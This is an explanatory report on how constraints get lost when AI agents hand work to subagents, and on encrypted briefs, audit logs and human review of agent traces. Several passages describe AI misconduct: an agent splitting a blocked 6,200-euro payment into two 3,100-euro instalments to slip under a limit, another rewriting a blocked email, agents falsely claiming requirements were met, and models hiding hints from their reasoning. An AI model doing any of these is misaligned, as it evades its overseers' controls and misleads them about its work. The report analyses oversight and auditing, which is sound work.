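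Liu picked these ten games because they had the largest losses, so they probably exaggerate the loss. Over all 56 games, the same model lost 0.64 marks, and writing each note from the full record recovered 0.39 of those marks. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, recovered only 40 per cent of its loss on its own ten worst games. The games are artificial, and Liu does not claim that losses in real work would be the same size.

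Liu's explanation is that a note contains conclusions, while a rule that takes several lives to discover is at first only scattered observations. The writer leaves these out because they don't yet seem to matter, so the next agent can't combine them with its own. Something similar could happen in bookkeeping if one subagent notices a new bank account on a supplier's invoice and another notices a changed telephone number the following week. If each reports only that its invoice matches the order, the orchestrator never sees the two signs of fraud together.

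### Four handoffs in a row

A simple calculation shows how small losses could add up. If every handoff keeps a constraint with probability *r*, independently of the others, the probability that it survives *n* handoffs is

*S* = *r*ⁿ

A constraint survives four handoffs with probability 0.81 when *r* = 0.95, and 0.66 when *r* = 0.90. The office manager's limit could easily go through four handoffs if the orchestrator compacts its context and briefs a checking agent, which then compacts its own context and briefs a payment agent.

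However, losses at successive handoffs are probably not independent. Suppose that 5 per cent of constraints are worded so confusingly that the first handoff always loses them, while the rest always survive. Then 95 per cent would survive all four handoffs. Survival could also fall below 81 per cent, because if the first summary turns a requirement into advice, the second is more likely to leave it out. One model often writes all the summaries, so the same kind of error may occur at every stage.

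Lost information can also come back. In Liu's chains, a fact that GPT-6.1 Sol stated correctly in one note was still correct in the next 89 per cent of the time, and a missing fact appeared in the next note 14 per cent of the time. Leaving aside facts that the notes got wrong, the share of facts in the notes should settle where gains and losses balance:

*x* = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.11) = 0.56

That is fairly close to the 50 per cent Liu observed. But Liu's agents could rediscover a rule by playing, whereas a payment agent can't work out the office manager's limit from the invoice, so a lost limit is probably lost for good. If each handoff has an 89 per cent chance of preserving the limit and a lost limit is never recovered, the probability that it survives four handoffs is 0.63.

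*AppSci-Bench* shows that such losses occur, but it doesn't give a rate per handoff that could be used for *r*. It found no loss in 263 of 292 builds, or about 0.90. However, the orchestrator may call its coding subagent many times in one build, and the paper counted a loss only if the name was missing from every call. The 292 builds also include three tasks for which it had no field name to check.

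### What handoffs are good for

Developers still have good reasons to use subagents. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* points out that everything an agent reads stays in its context, which slows it down and makes each later step more expensive. A subagent can search fifty files and return one paragraph. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* adds that several subagents can work at the same time. A subagent can also work with less data and fewer permissions. For example, one that looks up an exchange rate doesn't need the supplier's bank details or access to the company's account.

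Anthropic recommends subagents for side tasks that do not need the full context of the project, such as checking whether a program already has a date-formatting function. If a subagent's work keeps depending on what the main agent knows, that is a reason to move the work back into the main agent's loop. Checking whether an invoice matches an order may be a good task for a subagent, but deciding whether to pay is a poor one because the office manager attached a condition to payment.

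Keeping everything in one context is not safe either, because an instruction can evidently lose its effect when the context is long. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) tested a small open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, on arithmetic problems preceded by varying amounts of unrelated text. An instruction at the top told the model to end with a line in a set format. The model always complied when there was almost no extra text, but with about 63,000 tokens it left out the line in 51 of 200 answers. The number was still correct in 47 of those 51.

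Anchan and Sen propose a model for weighing these two risks. They call the accuracy that an agent loses as its context grows the attention tax, and the accuracy lost by starting from a summary the handoff tax. If a step fails with probability ε when the context has *c* tokens, its loss is

*g*(*c*) = −log(1 − ε(*c*))

The logarithm turns the product of the steps' success rates into a sum, so the losses of successive steps can be added. A single agent's context grows by *k* tokens at each step. A fresh agent starts from a summary of *s* tokens, but every handoff adds a loss of *h*. If *g* rises by λ for each token of context, a chain with a new agent at every step does better than a single agent once the number of steps *L* satisfies

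*L* > 2(*h* + λ*s*) / (λ*k*)

In the researchers' illustration, each step adds 400 tokens, a summary has 300, λ is 0.000005 and *h* is 0.02, so each handoff loses about 2 per cent. The threshold is then 21.5, and the chain is better from 22 steps onward. If *h* rises to 0.05, the chain is better only from 52 steps onward. Even when the chain is better, handing off after every step is wasteful. On a long task, the best number of steps per agent is about √(2*h*/(λ*k*)), which is between four and five with the first set of numbers.

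If an agent's accuracy doesn't fall as its context grows, handoffs only add losses. Anchan and Sen use this to explain why researchers disagree about multi-agent systems. Tran and Kiela proved that a single agent does at least as well as several with the same resources, but they assumed that the agent makes perfect use of its context. Meyerson and colleagues solved a million-step puzzle without an error by giving each step to a new agent. They passed on the complete state of the puzzle instead of a summary, so their handoffs lost almost nothing.

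Anchan and Sen tested their model on a bookkeeping task in which gpt-oss-20b had to keep a running balance through 20, 50 or 100 transactions, some of which referred to earlier ones only by number. They measured how much accuracy gpt-oss-20b lost as its context grew and how much it lost with each handoff note. They predicted that a chain of agents handling five transactions each would become more accurate than a single agent at about 10 transactions.

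| Transactions | Single agent: final balance correct | Chain: final balance correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The chain outperformed the single agent at all three task lengths, as predicted. But all three were above the predicted threshold, so the experiment didn't test whether a single agent does better on shorter tasks. The estimated handoff tax was 0.036, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so the results are consistent with no loss. They therefore support the benefit of short contexts more strongly than any particular size of handoff tax. A larger model whose accuracy falls more slowly with length would need a longer task before a chain did better.

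The model also treats steps as failing independently and any failure as a failure of the whole task. A deployer would have to weigh failures by their consequences, since an agent that misreads an invoice number creates some extra work, while one that loses a spending limit can send money that the company may not get back.

### Repairing the brief

The most direct remedy is to copy a constraint word for word. Srivastava and colleagues propose giving the coding subagent the interface specification as a file, so that the orchestrator doesn't have to describe it. They had not yet tried this in their own harness. They also ran three of their models in Claude Code or Codex, where the agent that read the specification file also wrote the code, and in those runs no model failed to read an attachment. A bookkeeping product could attach the office manager's original message to every brief, but some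 subagents would then see more of her data than they need.

Many developers give handoff notes fixed fields, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Sun and colleagues found that compression weakened 28 per cent of constraints when the fields were kept, compared with 97 per cent when it ran over several stages without them. Liu asked agents to keep a ledger of what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open, and found no benefit. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.57 with the ledger and 1.65 with an ordinary note of the same length. The two studies probably differ because of what the agents knew when they wrote their notes. A field for constraints only helps if an agent has already worked out a constraint to put in it.

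In *MarkovSim*, Lei, Chen and Zhang (2026) built a harness for engineering simulations around a fixed set of records. The harness saves its work to files and rebuilds the agent's context from them at set points. Each step of the plan includes an objective, an approach and a way to check the result. The system passed 16 of 18 runs on six test problems. That success rate doesn't show how much the fixed records contributed, because the harness also checked every step and could ask questions of a simulated engineer, played by another agent.

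Liu's results support writing each new summary from the full record. The harness can store the record outside the agent's working context and show it only to the writer of the summary. This takes storage, and the writer has to read more, but the next agent's context stays just as short. If the harness can't keep the record, a longer note is the next best choice. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose from 1.65 to 3.83 when Liu allowed 1,500 characters instead of 300.

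Sun and colleagues also repaired 64 damaged notes by restoring all four fields, then gave them to two executors. The executors recognised the constraint in 99 per cent of cases, up from 6 per cent, and forbidden actions fell from 85 per cent to zero. The instruction to stop mattered most. In a separate comparison, adding only that instruction reduced forbidden actions from 81 per cent to zero, while adding only the unmet condition reduced them to 73 per cent. A brief should therefore say "do not pay more than 5,000 euros without asking" rather than "the customer has not yet approved this sum", which leaves the subagent to work out whether to stop.

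Another approach is to leave the note as it is and check for authorisation just before the action. With the same 64 damaged notes, telling the executors to check for visible authorisation reduced the rate of forbidden actions from 85 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Giving them stricter instructions or showing them the result of a permission lookup reduced it to zero. However, a constraint was still weakened or missing in 95 per cent of the notes. An agent that later reads such a note, for example to plan the next payment, could make the mistake that the check prevented.

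These results may overstate how well the checks work. Every task in the study had an unresolved problem, so an executor that refused everything would have scored perfectly. The results don't show how many legitimate payments the checks would delay. The study also gave the executors the safe alternative alongside the proposed action, which made the right choice easier.

A check also needs a reliable source for the limit. If it reads only the brief, it can't enforce a condition that the orchestrator left out. The accounting software would have to take the 5,000-euro limit from the office manager's own message, or store it with the payment permission when she first sets it.

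### Handing work to another company's agent

Most of these repairs require control over both sides of the handoff. A deployer loses that control when its agent delegates to an agent that another company runs. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in 2025 and later transferred to the Linux Foundation, is a common standard for such cases. A company publishes an agent card, which lists its agent's skills and address and explains how to log in. Other agents can then send that agent tasks as messages and receive progress reports and results.

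The protocol's designers intended the agents to remain opaque to one another. An agent can accept a task without revealing its model, memory, plans or tools. Companies can therefore cooperate without giving away trade secrets or opening their internal systems to outsiders.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent delegates the payment to an agent run by a payment company. The accounting-software company can put the 5,000-euro limit into its message word for word, and its own records will show that it did. But it can't see whether the payment company's orchestrator copied the limit into a brief for a subagent, or whether a later compaction removed it. The protocol lets the remote agent pause and ask for more information, so it could request the office manager's approval, but it will do so only if the limit hasn't been lost inside the payment company's system.

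The accounting-software company can't correct a brief it never sees, but it can keep final approval of the payment. If the payment company's agent is only allowed to prepare the transfer, the accounting software can check the amount against the office manager's original message before releasing the money.

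## What the record contains and who may read it

Whether the office manager's questions can be answered from a trace depends on what the trace contains and who can read it. A deployer can't see the briefs inside another company's agent and may be unable to read those inside its own. Since June 2026, OpenAI's Codex has stored many of its orchestrators' briefs as encrypted text that only OpenAI can decrypt.

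### What a full trace would hold

A full trace of the 6,200-euro payment would include the model version and the whole context for each step. It would also include the model's reasoning, the orchestrator's brief, each tool call with its result, and any approval with the approver's name. Without the context and the brief, an investigator couldn't tell where the 5,000-euro limit was lost.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log can list every action and still be of little use. If it notes that an agent queried a database but leaves out the query and the answer, nobody can reconstruct what happened. The paper measures this with "record fidelity", the share of necessary fields preserved for each recorded action. Suppose an investigator needs the tool, the time, the amount and the recipient of a payment. An entry that reads "bank tool called at 14:02" has two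 of the four, so its record fidelity is 0.5.

The trace should also include failed attempts. In one of the researchers' examples, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewrites it and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log held only the final email, this would look routine. The bookkeeping agent could do something similar if the software blocked a payment of 6,200 euros for exceeding a limit and the agent then paid the supplier in two instalments of 3,100, each under the limit.

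There are also good reasons to limit who can read the full record. The trace of a single invoice may contain bank details, prices and private correspondence. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed records can conflict with privacy rules on keeping as little personal data as possible. They suggest redaction and restricted access, but have not established whether a redacted record would be enough for an audit.

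### Who can read it in two products

The table below compares two OpenAI products. Codex keeps its session logs on the user's computer. The multi-agent API, which is in beta, lets deployers build products in which a model starts and directs its own subagents. The last column covers what reaches OpenAI's servers in readable form, whether or not anyone at the company looks at it.

| Part of the trace | Codex user | Codex administrator in a company | Deployer using the multi-agent API | OpenAI |
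|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name of the chosen model | Not among the log events OpenAI names | Name of the model in the request, which all subagents share | Yes |
| Assembled context | Most of it, but not OpenAI's system message or compacted text | The user's prompts, if the company logs them | Its own instructions and OpenAI's published additions, but not compacted text | Yes |
| Reasoning | Ciphertext, sometimes with a summary | Not among the named events | Ciphertext, without a summary | Yes |
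| Briefs | Ciphertext or text, depending on the model | Not among the named events | Ciphertext | Yes |
| Tool calls | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the name of the agent that made the call | Yes |
| Tool results | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the deployer's own tools | Yes |
| Approvals | Yes | Yes | Whatever its own software records | Only if the deployer sends them |

The office manager has no column because what she can see depends on what the deployer displays. One sample program in OpenAI's documentation for the multi-agent API shows the user only the text of the root agent, OpenAI's name for the top orchestrator, and writes the subagents' text to a separate log. A deployer that copied this design could read much more than its customers could.

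Administrators get their information from exported logs. OpenAI says Codex can export events including user prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network connections. Customers with Enterprise or Edu accounts can also get activity logs through its Compliance Platform. At OpenAI itself, when a security program reports unusual activity on a computer, an AI agent reads the Codex logs to find the original request and the decisions that followed. If a subagent caused the alert, however, the original request may not explain what the subagent did, and an administrator would want the brief it was given.

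The deployer's log in the multi-agent API gives each agent a path. For example, "/root/reviewer/tester" shows that the root agent created the reviewer and the reviewer created the tester. The deployer can also read the "fork_turns" field, which controls how much of the earlier conversation a new agent receives. If its value is "all", the subagent probably received the office manager's original message, including the limit, even if the brief left out the limit.

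The agent's name also lets the deployer restrict which agents use which tools. All agents in OpenAI's multi-agent API can use every tool in the request, so a subagent told only to check an invoice could also call the bank tool. But the deployer's software, not OpenAI's servers, runs the deployer's own tools and returns the results, so it can check the name first and refuse a payment from an agent that should only be checking the invoice.

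### Reasoning in encrypted blocks

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning from users but offers a summary in some products. It also sends the reasoning, encrypted, to the client, which is the program on the user's or deployer's side.

The client needs the encrypted block because the model has to continue from its earlier reasoning after it calls a tool. The client returns the block with the tool's result, and OpenAI's server decrypts it and puts the reasoning back into the context. This way, OpenAI can avoid storing the readable text between requests.

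Codex handles compaction in much the same way, according to *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026), an analysis of its public code. OpenAI's server returns the shortened conversation as an encrypted block, which Codex sends with each later request. The user's messages mostly remain readable in the local log, so the user can see what was compacted but can't read the shortened version.

If the bookkeeping agent worked like this, the accounting-software company could confirm that the 5,000-euro limit was in the conversation at the start, but not that the model still had the limit in its context when it paid. In the multi-agent API, OpenAI automatically compacts the root agent's context and each subagent's context separately. A deployer can change the context length that triggers compaction but can't read the compacted context.

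A summary of reasoning can leave out a step, just as a handoff note can. Some users don't get a summary at all, because the multi-agent API doesn't support them. In July 2026, Hyrax's *Codex Encrypted Sub-Agent Prompts* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, reported that the reasoning summaries for GPT-5.6 in Codex had started to arrive as empty placeholders. That could have been a fault rather than a policy.

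Raw reasoning would not fully explain a model's action either. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and looked at cases in which the hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both models date from early 2025, and the figures for current ones may be quite different.

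In the invoice case, if the reasoning mentioned the limit, that would be good evidence that the model had received it, but failure to mention it would prove little. The brief is better evidence on this point because it is part of what the subagent received.

### Codex's encrypted briefs

On 5 June 2026, OpenAI merged pull request 26210, a proposed change titled "Encrypt multi-agent v2 message payloads", into Codex's public code. Before the change, a user could open the local log and read a brief such as "Review the authentication changes and report regressions." Afterwards, the same field contained encrypted text.

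*Codex Is Still Open Source* describes how a brief passes from the orchestrator to a subagent in the new system. The orchestrator's model writes the brief on OpenAI's servers, which encrypt it and send the ciphertext to the user's computer. Codex stores the ciphertext and returns it unchanged when it starts the subagent. The servers then decrypt it for the subagent's model. Codex can't read the brief, and its public code contains no means of decrypting it. OpenAI also removed the previews of encrypted tasks.

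The encryption covers the first task a subagent receives, later messages and follow-up tasks, but not the subagent's work. Users can still see its commands, the files it changed and the result it returned. OpenAI's Codex documentation from June 2026 also describes a command for switching to a subagent's thread and inspecting it while it runs.

The log of commands may show what went wrong, but often not why. If a subagent deletes the wrong file, the orchestrator may have given it the wrong task, or the subagent may have misread the right one. The log would look the same in both cases. *Codex Is Still Open Source* argues that encrypting briefs is a bigger step than encrypting reasoning, because a brief sets another agent to work. That seems right, because developers can change the instructions that led to a bad brief, but if they can't tell which agent made the mistake, they have to guess what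 to fix.

#### Which models it affected

Codex has two systems for delegation, and the model determines which one it uses. OpenAI encrypted briefs only in the newer system, MultiAgentV2. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, GPT-5.5 users for a time could not turn the encryption off, even with the setting meant to do so, but OpenAI apparently switched that model back to readable briefs. By mid-July, the encryption applied to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. The smallest version, GPT-5.6 Luna, still used the older system and readable briefs.

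Hyrax reported that Sol's own settings activated the new system, so users could get it without choosing it. Several developers also reported handoffs that failed because the servers could not decrypt the brief, sometimes even when the orchestrator and the subagent used the same model.

#### The request for a readable copy

Ignat Remizov, chief technology officer of the payment service Zolvat, opened issue 28058 in the Codex repository on 13 June. The full title of *Regression* (Remizov, 2026) describes the problem as the loss of a "readable task audit trail". He proposed keeping two versions of each brief, an encrypted one for delivery to the subagent and a readable one in the user's local history. This would restore the user's record without requiring OpenAI to change its delivery system.

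Accounts of OpenAI's response differ, even on the same blog. On 25 July, Vaughan (2026) wrote in *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* that an OpenAI contributor had declined the changes and said "the protocol remains under development". Two days later, Vaughan (2026) wrote that the issue was still open and that OpenAI had not officially responded. Both can be true if the contributor was not speaking for the company. Either way, OpenAI had not adopted the proposal by 27 July.

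In November 2026, OpenAI's documentation for the multi-agent API covered models up to GPT-6.2 and still presented briefs and messages between agents as encrypted strings. It listed all GPT-5.6 models, with no exception for Luna. A developer who chose Luna to keep briefs readable in Codex might therefore be unable to read them after moving to the API. The documentation doesn't cover Codex's local logs, so it doesn't show whether Codex users have since received a readable copy.

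#### Possible reasons

OpenAI had not explained the encryption when The Decoder reported on it, and the pull request included no reason for it. A common guess is that OpenAI wants to prevent distillation. An orchestrator's briefs show how a strong model divides a task, so a competitor could use them to train a weaker model. The Decoder notes that people had recently suspected Zhipu AI of distilling its open model GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

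The Decoder considers privacy just as plausible an explanation. OpenAI already encrypts reasoning to avoid storing the readable text between requests, and it may have extended the same method to briefs.

The readable copy Remizov proposes would be on the user's own computer, so OpenAI would not have to store anything, and privacy alone is a weak reason to refuse it. But it would defeat protection against distillation, because a competitor could collect the briefs from its own logs. If OpenAI still refused once the protocol was finished, distillation would become the more likely explanation. A refusal while engineers are still changing the system is much weaker evidence for that explanation.

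#### Workarounds

In *Encrypted Subagent Delegation*, Vaughan (2026) suggested using Luna in the meantime, although its reasoning is weaker. Developers could also start several Codex sessions from their own program, which would write each brief, or at least pass it on in readable form, and could save a copy. This takes more work, and developers lose Codex's built-in coordination of subagents.

A deployer can also avoid delegation. OpenAI's API documentation suggests instructing the model to start subagents only if the user explicitly asks for them. In the invoice example, a single agent could read the request, check the order and ask for approval, so there would be no brief between agents to lose or decrypt.

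### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of whether a log identifies everyone behind an action. They define the true responsibility chain of an action as the list of parties from its immediate executor back to the person who started the task. An investigator reads the log in the same direction and stops at the first gap. If *d*ᵢ is the true length of the chain for action *i*, *r*ᵢ the length recovered before the first gap, and *n* the number of actions that matter for the audit, then

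attribution completeness = (1/*n*) Σᵢ 1[*r*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ]

attribution chain depth = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *r*ᵢ

Attribution completeness is the share of actions whose whole delegation chain appears in the log. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties the log identifies per action. The invented log below covers four actions in the invoice task.

| Action | True chain, starting with the executor | Parties named in the log | *d* | *r* |
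|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate the check | Orchestrator, office manager | Both | 2 | 2 |
| Look up the order | Order archive, subagent, orchestrator, office manager | All four | 4 | 4 |
| Pay the supplier | Bank tool, subagent, orchestrator, office manager | Bank tool, subagent | 4 | 2 |
| Email a confirmation | Mail tool, subagent, orchestrator, office manager | Mail tool, orchestrator, office manager | 4 | 1 |

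Two of the four chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 2/4 = 0.5. Attribution chain depth is (2 + 4 + 2 + 1)/4 = 2.25, compared with a true average of 3.5. Three of the email's four parties appear in the log, but the email adds only 1 to the total because the subagent is missing. Without it, an investigator can't connect the mail tool to the orchestrator.

Chain depth is hard to interpret without the true lengths. A product with two parties in every chain could have a perfect log and a depth of 2, lower than this defective one. Nian and colleagues therefore make completeness a condition for an auditable system and use depth only as a diagnostic. Measuring completeness also requires knowing the true chain, which developers know in a test but investigators of a real incident usually don't.

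A log can also do well on both measures without answering the main question. A deployer using the multi-agent API could combine its own customer records with the agents' paths and identify every party behind the payment. Completeness would be 1, but the brief would still be encrypted, so the deployer would know that the orchestrator gave the subagent a task but not whether the task included the limit.

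Nian and colleagues describe this situation with a third possible audit result. An auditor may find that an agent complied with a rule, that it violated the rule, or that the log doesn't contain enough information to tell. They prove that the third result occurs whenever a field required by the rule is missing from every relevant entry, however many entries there are. For example, if all the briefs are ciphertext, a deployer can't check whether even one of them follows a rule that every brief must state the user's spending limit.

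Recording more of the chain doesn't have to slow an agent down much. Some of the same researchers built Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the deployer's rules and records the result of that check before the tool runs. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, whereas a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. However, Aegis reliably records only the agent that made the call and its session, not the rest of the chain.

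When a log is missing, the output may still contain some information about which agents produced it. Nian and colleagues cite a method called implicit execution tracing, which puts a faint statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. Someone with the right key can later use the signal to estimate which agent wrote which passage. In tests with groups of four to six agents, the method attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. When the researchers removed all the agents' names from the text, agent-level attribution was only 22 to 24 per cent, compared with at most 4 per cent for other methods.

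The operator has to build in the signals beforehand, so the office manager couldn't use this method on an ordinary report. Even with the signals, she would learn only who wrote "Invoice matches, 6,200 euros paid." The method can't recover the brief that led to the payment, because the report doesn't contain it.

### What companies publish

People without access to a trace have to rely on public documentation, which describes a product in general, not what it did with a particular invoice. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents in their index, 1,350 in all, and found no public information for 198 (about 15 per cent). This count weights every item equally, regardless of how much it matters to a user.

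Only four of the 30 agents had their own system card, a document in which a developer describes a system's capabilities, tests and known risks. A card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because the model's developer can't test every harness, tool and set of permissions that a deployer might add. These additions determine whether an agent can, for example, pay an invoice.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores the developers of base models from 0 to 100 on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index, since the 2025 edition added new questions and included companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Scores varied widely, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and Midjourney at 14.

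## Whether people and programs can find the error in a record

Even if the accounting-software company obtains the whole trace of the 6,200-euro payment, with every brief in readable form, someone still has to find the mistake in it. In several experiments in 2026, researchers gave people complete traces and varied the presentation. Better presentation often saved readers time or effort, but it helped them much less in noticing that an agent had gone wrong.

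### Looking something up and noticing a mistake

A well-arranged trace helps a reader who already has a question. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested AgentGUI, a program that sorts an agent's reasoning, tool calls and files into separate views. Eight participants each answered 14 or 15 questions about one finished run using AgentGUI, and as many about another using the agent's ordinary dashboard. The questions included how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. Participants took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the dashboard. Their accuracy was 93 per cent with AgentGUI and 80 per cent with the dashboard, though a single score of 50 per cent with the dashboard accounts for part of that difference.

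These participants knew what they were looking for, and they knew from the quiz where to look. The office manager would know neither if she only wondered whether the agent had handled her invoice properly.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to hers in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. In their final study, 12 participants each judged eight answers from Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants had the ordinary trace for half of the answers. For the other half, they had a new interface that also listed the task's requirements, showed which ones the agent had met, and stated its assumptions.

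Accuracy was 73 per cent with the ordinary trace and 77 per cent with the new interface, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from judgements of correct answers. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the ordinary trace.

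The new interface also made participants who accepted a wrong answer more confident: they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace. There were only 11 such judgements per interface, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. One possible cause is the green tick beside each completed requirement. The researchers prepared these ticks by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got one.

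### When the process looks reasonable

An earlier study in the same paper shows how people miss such errors. Twelve participants asked Magentic-UI how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right answer.

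The researchers then tried three ways of condensing a trace. Participants could still open the full trace each time.

| Presentation | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Short text with links to evidence | 52% | 294 seconds |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

This comparison is weak evidence for any one layout because each was tested on a different set of tasks and only 12 people took part. The participants' explanations are more informative. Several who had accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process seemed sensible, and one commented that "the overall process looks quite reasonable".

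A flowchart of the invoice payment would probably look reasonable too. It would show that the agent read the invoice, found the order, compared the two and paid. Those are the right steps, but during the comparison the agent wrongly attributed a difference of 300 euros to delivery charges. The office manager would have to look at the amounts to find the mistake.

In another experiment, a diagram did help. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned finished runs into graphs of operations and the data passed between them. Twenty regular users of AI agents found more errors with the graph than in a prompt-only condition, but they succeeded mainly when they cross-checked several sources of evidence. A diagram may therefore help readers find the documents they need to compare, but it may mislead them if they judge the run by the diagram alone.

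A written summary can also hide an error. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a researcher who concluded from an agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully. The record of the run showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

Atlas displays a long research run as a tree, with branches for the directions the agent pursued, postponed or ruled out. Fourteen researchers reviewed one run in Atlas and another in a standard workspace with a chat and a file viewer. Both contained the complete transcript, including the abandoned directions. Participants still rated their understanding of the agent's decisions at a median of 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Their reported workload was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it, on a 20-point scale.

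Participants had the same access to the record in both conditions, so the difference must come from how Atlas arranged it. But the study measured how well participants felt they understood the run, not whether they found mistakes in it. In the Magentic-UI result, confidence rose but error detection didn't, so a high rating for understanding is not good evidence that a reader would have caught the error.

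### Choices that nobody asked the agent to make

An answer can fail to meet the user's needs even when the trace contains no error, because it satisfies the request as written. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of an aquarium visit. The agent reports the correct price for residents of the state, but some of the children live elsewhere. The teacher checks the price against the website, finds it correct, and then has to pay a surcharge at the door.

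The office manager's request also did not specify what counted as a match. An agent could require identical amounts, or it could allow for delivery charges. Asking her about every such choice would remove much of the benefit of delegating, so the researchers proposed showing her the alternatives afterwards.

The researchers tested this with 48 people who knew some statistics but were not expert analysts. Participants estimated the answer to a research question, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. They then saw results that the researchers presented as an AI agent's work, and estimated again. In one condition they saw a single analysis, and in the other three or nine. All the analyses were defensible, although some found a positive effect and others a negative one.

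The researchers measured deference by the weight of advice:

*W* = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (displayed value − initial estimate)

Someone who first estimates 10, sees a result of 30 and moves to 25 has a weight of 15/20, or 0.75. A person who ignores the result has a weight of 0, and one who adopts it completely has a weight of 1.

Participants gave an extreme result about 0.28 less weight when they also saw alternative analyses. They spent about 138 seconds longer on the material and found it more demanding. Showing nine analyses was not clearly better than showing three. Participants who had seen only one analysis rarely proposed a specific alternative. This suggests that opening a trace won't be enough to make readers think of the options missing from it.

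The experiment shows that people rely on whichever result they happen to see. But the single analysis was always the most extreme one available, so the experiment probably exaggerates how far this would mislead people in ordinary use, where many results are closer to the middle.

*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested showing users such choices while the agent was still working. The study's program, Sidecar, adds a panel beside the chat that lists decisions the agent has made without instructions and suggests what to do next. Sixteen participants built small web tools or generated short videos, once with the panel and once without. With the panel, their median rating for having considered alternatives they would not have thought of alone rose from 4 to 6 out of 7. The rating for mental demand also rose, from 2.5 to 5.

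Pu and colleagues did not measure whether people deferred less to the agent, so the only evidence on deference comes from the statistics experiment. Sidecar's advantage is its timing, since six participants discovered an unwanted decision before the agent had finished. This would matter a great deal for a payment, because the office manager can refuse a pending transfer but may not be able to recover money that has left the account.

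Choosing what to list is difficult. One participant, a designer without a coding background, saw decisions about an algorithm that she had deliberately left to the agent, but she wanted to know where it had got its spacing and font. The office manager would likewise have little use for a note on how the agent converted the invoice from PDF to text, unless the conversion changed the amount.

### Visibility and the willingness to delegate

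*So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers, users and auditors want different things from a record. The finding comes from interviews with 13 people at one large technology organisation who had built multi-agent systems. For debugging, one participant wanted to know exactly what information each agent had at every moment. For users, the interviewees mostly recommended clear statements of what a system can and can't do, high-level summaries, and pictures of how the agents work together. Those concerned with compliance wanted to trace which data had led to an answer.

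The "catch-22", in one interviewee's view, is that customers need transparency before they can rely on a system for long, but don't ask for it until they have proof that the system works. Another interviewee observed that developers usually start to think about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, a company can't recover its agents' briefs if it didn't record them.

The interviewees built these systems as well as using them, so their views on what ordinary users want are partly second-hand. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) used interviews and a survey to study software practitioners' own use of agents. It found that practitioners understand agents mainly through what they can see, and that they care about being able to work out afterwards what happened.

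Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers before building Atlas. All 12 reported delegating more when they could see that an agent's decisions were relevant and productive, and less when they couldn't. One had become reluctant to delegate long tasks after an agent's hidden decisions caused serious trouble. When the agent set out its options and reasons, another interviewee followed its first recommendation about 80 per cent of the time.

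This willingness to delegate is justified only if visible decisions are also better, or if users catch the bad ones. The Magentic-UI experiment gives some reason for doubt. If a clearer display makes people delegate more without helping them find more errors, more errors could get through. None of these studies followed users long enough to show whether this happens.

Most of the participants were also unlike the office manager. All 28 people in the three Magentic-UI studies worked for a large technology firm, as did the 28 whom Pu and colleagues interviewed or tested. The Atlas participants were researchers or research engineers. Even the 48 people in the statistics experiment, whom the researchers classed as novices, had to know some Python.

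An office manager would probably find a raw trace harder to read than they did. One non-technical interviewee in the Sidecar study could not evaluate what the agent was doing and said, "I basically trust it". But the office manager would know things that a software engineer does not. One researcher in the Atlas interviews discovered that a single wrong condition in the code had invalidated an experiment, because an expert in the field could tell that the result looked suspicious. Similarly, the office manager may know that this supplier never charges for delivery.

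### Programs that name the responsible agent

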